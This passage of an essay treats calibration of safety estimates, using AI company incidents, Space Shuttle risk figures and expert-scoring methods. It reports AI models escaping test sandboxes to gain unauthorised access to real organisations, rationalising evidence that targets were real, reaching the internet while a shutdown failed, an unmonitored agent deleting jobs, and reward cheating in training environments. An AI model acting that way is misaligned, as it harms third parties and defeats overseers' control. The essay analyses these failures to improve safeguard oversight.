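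Anthropic added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low", which ai.rud.is reads as a precaution that the formal reasoning did not require. But doubt about an argument is a good reason to raise an estimate of risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is flawed. The overall risk depends heavily on the chance of a flaw:

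$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0002 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0011$$

If surprising incidents raise the chance of a flaw from 1% to 10%, the risk rises more than fivefold, even though the argument hasn't changed. Anthropic published no numbers, so readers can't tell whether it changed its estimate by that much or hardly at all.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and had it review a draft of the report. The model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company". If each of the senior people involved had written down a probability, the report could have shown how much they disagreed.

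Anthropic also redefined its threshold for novel weapons, as it had for automated research. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" someone make such weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic was also less sure than before about the newest model in the report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

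### Anthropic's search of past test runs

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that the environments for some of its security tests had an internet connection. These tests measure whether a model can break into computer systems, and they are supposed to take place in sealed environments with fictional targets. Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran some of the tests, had both believed there was no connection, and the instructions to the models stated this as fact.

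On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Across six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the unauthorised access.

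Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting to look. The earliest dated from April, so evidence had been in its records for about three months before anybody had a reason to search for it. This fits Panko's case for compulsory testing.

How wrong the belief was depends on whether it concerned a single run or the whole set of environments. An engineer who had given each run a 0.01% chance of reaching a real system would have been close to the actual rate of about 1 in 23,500, but one who had given a 1% chance that at least one environment was open would have been badly wrong. Thousands of runs can share one badly configured environment, so they are not separate tests of whether the environments were sealed. Students had the same trouble moving between the risk of an error in one cell and the risk in a whole spreadsheet.

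A broader check of recent internal tests found more misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure, acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

Anthropic's explanation also changed during that month. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it described an operational failure together with two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Searching the records can establish what a model did without settling what kind of failure it was. An engineer who had predicted no alignment failure would have seemed right in July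 but wrong by the end of August.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI has stated more clearly what it believed before one of its safeguards failed. In its safety case for a training run, the company assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to its report, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On September 20, 2026, a research model that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot service.

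The assumption about monitoring held up, since monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Quick detection is of little use without a working shutdown, as in the example of the company that must take its system offline within seven days.

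OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS, it planned to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and red-teaming the system further. A month before the incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described an earlier two-week pause in which the company "further hardened and red-teamed our research environments". Either the red-teamers missed the gap or a later change created it, so the recent red-teaming had given less protection than it seemed to.

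Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a probability for any of the beliefs that turned out to be wrong. Even if they had, being wrong once would not show that their engineers were overconfident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports one forecast OpenAI has made since, that it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. That forecast could be scored if it included a probability and a date.

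### From a fault to a wrong verdict

None of these faults caused a catastrophe, so they don't refute a verdict that a catastrophe is unlikely. A filter can be off for eleven months without anyone misusing the model. But the verdict was partly based on the safeguards, so it loses support when one of them turns out not to have worked.

Spreadsheet auditors decide in advance which errors are big enough to count, such as a result that is wrong by 5%. An AI company could likewise set a rule in advance, such as counting a filter as faulty if it stops running for more than a day on any platform. Without such a rule, the company decides whether a fault was serious after finding it, when it has an interest in the answer.

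The published faults are not a random sample either. Anthropic searched its test runs because OpenAI had just reported an incident, and companies usually notice faults that do visible damage. The August report describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's computing clusters. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but nobody was monitoring it, so there is no monitoring record to confirm this. Staff learned what had happened only because the jobs were gone, so an unmonitored agent that deleted nothing would probably have gone unnoticed.

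Companies also choose what to disclose. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not said which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents. Mythos 5's review of the August report includes an objection that Anthropic redacted an entire incident, which the review describes as among the most informative about alignment.

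Yet a company that discloses faults may look worse than one that never searched for any. Suppose two companies each have ten faulty safeguards. One inspects all its safeguards, catches 60% of the faults and publishes all six. The other inspects a tenth of its safeguards just as well and will probably find one fault or none. A reader who compares only the counts will wrongly trust the second company more. The August report somewhat improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. He also doubts the company's argument that monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model, given how long the test incidents went unnoticed. Both reactions are reasonable. To compare companies fairly, readers would need to know how much each one inspected and what share of planted faults its inspectors found.

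### Predictions that an inspection could score

A company can use faults it discovers later to test its engineers' confidence only if the engineers stated that confidence beforehand. To make a usable prediction, engineers need to name a safeguard, define what counts as a fault, and give a date, an inspector and a probability. The beliefs in these three cases could have been stated this way.

| What the company believed or assumed | A prediction that an inspection could score |
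|---|---|
| The filters cover the traffic that matters | On a day chosen at random, the filters will be running on every platform that contractors use |
| The test environments have no internet connection | An inspector who tests 50 environments will find no open connection |
| Monitoring will catch a model that reaches the internet | In an unannounced drill, the run will stop within five minutes of the first alert |

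For the first row, nobody would have thought to ask for a probability about the contractor platforms, because Anthropic's February report had overlooked them. A general question can cover such omissions, for example how likely the company is to find, within a year, any place where a filter should have been running but wasn't.

Anthropic has come close to collecting the right data. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments, the sets of tasks on which its models practise, and asked the environments' owners to test and fix them. Reviews during the freeze flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. If each owner had first written down the chance that their environment would be flagged, Anthropic would have had many comparable predictions, each with an outcome that someone else decided. Some of these outcomes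 would have been wrong, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. A second reviewer could recheck a random sample of the dismissed flags and of the environments that passed.

Inspecting even a few dozen safeguards would be enough to detect serious overconfidence. If engineers give each of 40 safeguards a 5% chance of being faulty, they expect two faults. If inspectors find six, the engineers were probably overconfident, because six or more faults would occur only about 1.4% of the time if the estimates were well calibrated. If tests with planted faults show that the inspectors catch 60%, the true number is probably nearer ten. The 1.4% figure assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so the setting that turned off both the biological filters and their log should count as a single failure.

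The company should inspect safeguards chosen at random, because inspecting only the suspicious ones would make engineers look more overconfident than they are. It should also inspect each safeguard as it was when the engineer made the prediction. An engineer who gives a filter a 40% chance of being faulty ought to repair it, but if the inspector checks it after the repair, an accurate warning will look like needless pessimism. If the company kept a copy of the original configuration, the engineer could repair the filter without distorting the score.

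Outside assessors are well placed to collect such predictions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, began examining the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside in November 2026. They could ask engineers for sealed estimates before each inspection and publish the scores without revealing how the safeguards work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, could request similar estimates. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to commission outside reviews of risk reports, but the trust did not use it for the August report.

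## Rare failures: Space Shuttle estimates and experts scored on known questions

Inspecting a few dozen safeguards can show whether engineers are overconfident about faults that affect one safeguard in ten, but not about a catastrophe that should happen once in many thousands of deployments or has never happened. Panko needed only 35 spreadsheets to show his students' overconfidence because 30 of them contained errors. If the true rate had been 1 in 100,000, he would almost certainly have found no errors, and a student who estimated 1 in 1,000 would have looked as well calibrated as one who estimated 1 in a million.

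The Space Shuttle is an unusual case in which estimates of how likely a rare disaster was could be checked. People at different levels of the programme gave very different estimates, and the Shuttle then flew often enough to show which were closer.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the investigating commission's report, that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

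The fleet flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, according to NASA's *The Space Shuttle*. Two ended in disaster, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003, for a rate of 1 in 68. Two losses are too few to estimate the risk precisely, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. But they are enough to reject the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that risk, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

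As usual with rare disasters, this difference is barely visible in the Brier score. The engineers' estimate scores 0.0146 and the managers' 0.0148. It is more informative to compare how probable each estimate makes the actual record, because two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. A news report posted on the space-history site collectSPACE describes a later NASA safety study that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's last flight. NASA had hindsight. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, an analysis of this kind, used knowledge from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk from the first launch onwards. If the later figures are right, the engineers' estimate for the early flights was about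 ten times too low and the managers' about 10,000 times too low.

Some of the engineers also had an advantage over the managers because they already knew about the accident when Feynman interviewed them for the inquiry. The managers' view was recorded before the accident, in a February 1985 NASA document that stated that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Sources also differ on the managers' estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes NASA's director of shuttle operations as putting the agency's estimate of the risk before Challenger at 1 in 10,000, which would still have been far too low.

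Feynman's figures for the Shuttle's main engines complicate the idea that builders know best.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines make a mission fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The company that built the engines was over 30 times as optimistic as NASA's own engineers. We can't tell from the flight record which of them was right, because neither disaster began in the main engines. Challenger was lost after a booster seal failed, and Columbia after foam struck a wing. Even if the engines had carried a 1 in 300 risk of destroying the Shuttle per flight, there would have been a 64% chance of no such loss in 135 flights. So the Shuttle is good evidence that engineers can judge a system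 better than the managers above them, but not that the people who built a part are its best judges.

Managers estimated the same chance of failure, 1 in 100,000, for the engines as for the whole Shuttle, which could be right only if nothing else on the vehicle could fail. An outsider could have spotted this inconsistency without any flight data.

Feynman also describes a simpler way to estimate the risk. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, looked at all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs might lower this to 1 in 50, and Feynman thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two such rockets, so a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each would put the risk from the boosters alone at about 1 in 50 per flight. This base rate, taken from cruder,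 uncrewed rockets, was closer to the Shuttle's final record than the managers' judgement was.

### Warnings that looked like successes

When disasters are rare, smaller failures can reveal that the risk is higher than people claim. On several flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters. The seals were not supposed to erode. On one flight, the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

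Officials also relied on a mathematical model of the erosion based on data from a similar material, but some of those data points were twice what the model predicted. Nobody understood why the erosion varied so much between flights, so a few safe flights gave little reason to expect that the next one would be safe.

The rules for the engines changed in a similar way. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA moved to a limit of 1,375 seconds, though it had already found a crack at that running time. It then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. By that definition no engine had failed, and an engineer who had predicted no failures would have had a perfect record.

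The Shuttle's software team, by contrast, treated small failures as serious. A separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and the team investigated any error the group found. The testers had found such errors only about six times in the programme's history. That count is more useful than a record of safe flights because it shows how often the developers had passed faulty code to the testers.

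### What a run of successes can prove

A clean record limits how high a risk could be, and the limit is easy to calculate. If each trial has a chance p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

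The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | The risk could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 24 (Shuttle flights before Challenger's) | 1 in 8 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Twenty-four safe flights were therefore compatible with the risk of about 1 in 10 that NASA later calculated. Feynman put the limit lower, saying that a string of perfect flights shows only that the risk per flight is probably less than one divided by the number of flights. But a system with exactly that risk would complete every flight safely about 37% of the time, so three divided by the number of flights is a safer limit.

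Suppose an AI company sends 300 dangerous requests to a filter, and the filter blocks them all. The true failure rate might be 1 in a million, but it might also be 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, 10,000 of every million such requests would get through. To claim a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which is 1,000 times lower than 1 in 100, the company needs evidence beyond these tests.

That evidence could come from understanding how the system works. Feynman preferred that engineers build an engine from the bottom up, testing the materials and then each part before assembling the whole, because they learn how each part fails. NASA designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, so its engineers had to discover weaknesses in the finished product. Large AI models have a similar drawback, since developers train the whole model first and then try to understand its parts.

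The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request may amount to only a few independent tests. Attackers keep trying until something works, then tell others, rather than sending requests at random.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Few companies can run 300,000 realistic trials before releasing a model, so companies will often have to use an expert's estimate of a rare failure that they cannot check. Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988 that organisers check the same expert's answers to other questions whose answers are known. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the resulting method, called the classical model, in *Expert Elicitation*. More than a hundred expert panels have used it, on subjects from volcanoes to public health.

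The organiser mixes the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, with seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. Experts answer separately and, unlike members of a Delphi panel, don't revise their estimates towards one another's. For each quantity, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For example, an engineer might answer 4, 9 and 20 when asked how many ways past a filter a red team will find next month.

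These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organiser counts how many of the true answers fall into each interval and calculates

$$\text{statistic} = 2M\left(s_1 \ln\frac{s_1}{0.05} + s_2 \ln\frac{s_2}{0.45} + s_3 \ln\frac{s_3}{0.45} + s_4 \ln\frac{s_4}{0.05}\right)$$

where M is the number of seed questions and each s is the share of true answers in that interval. The statistic is zero if the shares match the expert's probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and the true answers fall 3, 3, 2 and 2 in the four intervals.

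| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the sum in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 3 | −0.122 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 2 | 0.277 |

The contributions add up to 0.531, and multiplying by 2 × 10 gives a statistic of about 10.6. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the method approximates with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here the score is about 0.014. Higher calibration scores are better, unlike Brier scores. This expert's ranges were much too narrow, since five of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only one.

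An expert could score well by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so the method adds an information score. This score compares the expert's answers with an even spread over the whole range of possible values. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of an expert estimating a percentage, where answers of 30%, 50% and 70% have an information score of 0.55 and the narrower answers of 40%, 50% and 60% have a score of 1.14.

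The organiser then multiplies the two scores and gives each expert a share of the weight in proportion to the result:

$$\text{weight of an expert} = \frac{\text{calibration} \times \text{information}}{\text{total of this product over all experts}}$$

Suppose the expert with a calibration score of 0.014 has an information score of 2, and a colleague scores 0.83 for calibration and 0.8 for information. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.028 and 0.664, so the weights are 4% and 96%. The first expert gets little weight despite giving narrower ranges, because those ranges are often wrong. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The organiser usually chooses the cutoff that makes the combined estimate perform best on the seed questions. The organiser then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for each target question.

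With only ten seed questions, the calibration score is fairly crude. The highest possible score is 0.83, because ten answers can't be divided exactly into shares of 5% and 45%, and the chi-squared approximation fits poorly. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts whose answers were identical, except that one expert's middle value was exactly right on four questions. The more accurate expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the method counts an exactly correct middle value as falling in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such a difference, but it would still give the less accurate expert about twice the weight. They recommend at least 15 seed questions, rather than the eight to ten Cooke first suggested.

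### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

Experts are often badly calibrated even in their own fields. Colson and Cooke examined 33 panels from 2006 to March 2015 and found that only 87 of about 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05. About a third scored below 0.0001. On one panel, nine specialists estimated what invasive species cost the Great Lakes, and their scores ranged from 0.45 to less than two in a billion. A weighted combination that used only two of the nine scored 0.93, while an equal average of all nine scored 0.04. The two methods gave similar middle estimates of the damage and differed mainly in their ranges, which were about a third wider for the equal average.

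An expert's reputation is a poor substitute for testing their judgment. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications, but not performance. An AI company that gives its most respected engineer the final word on a risk may be wrongly treating reputation as a sign of accuracy.

Researchers test the weights fairly by calculating them from some of the seed questions and trying them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good. Cooke invented the method and took part in this analysis, but he and a co-author had published the data from the earlier panels for others to study.

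This test shows that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions, but not that it carries over to the target question, which is what a decision-maker needs to know. Researchers later observed the true answers to the target questions in only two of 45 earlier studies, and in none of the 33 newer ones. This is hard to avoid, because organisers turn to experts when they can't get the answer directly.

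There are reasons to expect some loss of skill. Experts do no better than other people on general-knowledge questions, and their scores on those questions don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on one another. Colson and Cooke write that there may be no expertise on outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. Whether executives would shut down a profitable model may be one of those outcomes.

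The method also works best for quantities. A version for yes-or-no questions exists, but organisers have rarely used it, and it needs many more seed questions.

### Experts forecasting AI

Forecasts about AI have accidentally supplied some seed questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

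The experts' 0.3% therefore rested partly on a belief about AI that was already out of date. The institute had also asked for their estimate if AI improved, so readers could see that the 1.5% figure was now more relevant. A safety team can keep its estimates useful in the same way, by asking engineers how much their answer would change if a model passed a certain test. The epidemic estimates are for 2028, so nobody can check them yet.

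Experts made the opposite mistake about what AI could do in practice. In a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compared the results with forecasts from 77 people, including superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about world events.

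| | Finished all three main tasks with the internet only | With language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard these tasks are for a beginner. Experts who expected high test scores too late also overestimated practical help, so a company can't correct their forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

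Parry and colleagues then used a method close to Cooke's. They ranked the forecasters on 12 questions with known outcomes and looked at the probability the best 15 gave to a major outbreak in 2028. The best group's median was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. The middle half of all forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, and the middle half of the best group's still ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%. People who do well on questions with known answers can still disagree widely about the probability of a rare catastrophe.

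Most people have underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from that period, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. According to Todd, developments the leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

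Company leaders may have predicted AI progress more accurately than outsiders because they can see unreleased models. But they also have a financial interest in predicting fast progress, and anyone who habitually does so will look accurate when progress is fast. The same optimism could make a leader too confident that a safeguard works. NASA's managers also had inside knowledge and a reason to believe in their product, yet their estimates were worse than their engineers'. Leaders' accuracy in predicting capabilities is therefore weak evidence for trusting their judgement of safety.

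Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Accuracy can also vary between similar questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the same survey's median was 62% and the result was 82%. A company that had tested its forecasters only on mathematics would have trusted them too much on hacking, which matters more for safety.

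### Seed questions for a safety team

AI companies run tests often enough to write good seed questions. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the target question and by whether the answer exists yet. Suppose the target question is what share of serious attempts to get help with a weapon will get past a new model's filter in its first year.

| Kind of seed question | How desirable | Example |
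|---|---|---|
| Same subject, answer still to come | Most desirable | What share of next month's red-team attempts will get past the filter? |
| Same subject, answer exists but the engineers haven't seen it | Reasonably desirable | What share got past it in an unpublished test last month? |
| Related subject, answer still to come | Reasonably desirable | What share of planted bugs will the code monitor catch next month? |
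| Related subject, answer exists | Last resort | What share of planted bugs did it miss in an old test? |

A team could also ask its engineers to predict what score the next model will get on a test of dangerous skills, how many minutes the next shutdown drill will take, or how many conversations reviewers will flag in a week. Fifteen such questions might take a month or two to resolve. Each engineer would then have an individual record of predictions and results, whereas a survey about one model gives many opinions but only one outcome to check them against.

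The engineers who answer the seed questions should not run the tests or choose what counts as a success. Whoever writes the questions will usually need help from someone who knows the subject, and that person can't take part as an expert. The seed questions should ask for the same kind of answer as the target question, so a team that wants a percentage for the filter should ask for percentages throughout.

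Companies could give the same questions to AI forecasters as an easy comparison. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their success declines on less ordinary ones. An engineer who can't beat such a system at predicting next month's test results has little basis for claiming special insight into them. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the AI has no past cases to go on, just like the engineer.

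Even a perfect record on seed questions is weak evidence that an engineer can estimate very small probabilities. If all 15 true answers fell inside the engineer's ranges, the true miss rate could still be nearly 20% by the rule of three. To show that events the engineer calls 1 in 1,000 are that rare, the team would need about 3,000 such predictions with none of the events occurring. Ordinary test results can reveal that events an engineer rates at 5% happen 30% of the time, but not that events rated at 1 in 100,000 happen 1 time in 1,000.

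A team can get closer by asking about the smaller failures that would come before a disaster, as the eroded seals came before Challenger. Suppose engineers expect a model to make 20 attempts a year to get around its restrictions, and put the chance that any one of them leads to a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. Together, these estimates imply a yearly risk of about 1 in 500. The team can score the first estimate within a year, and although it can't score the second, it can record how many safeguards were still working when each attempt stopped. If half of the attempts stopped with only one safeguard left, the estimate of 1 in 10,000 would be hard to defend.
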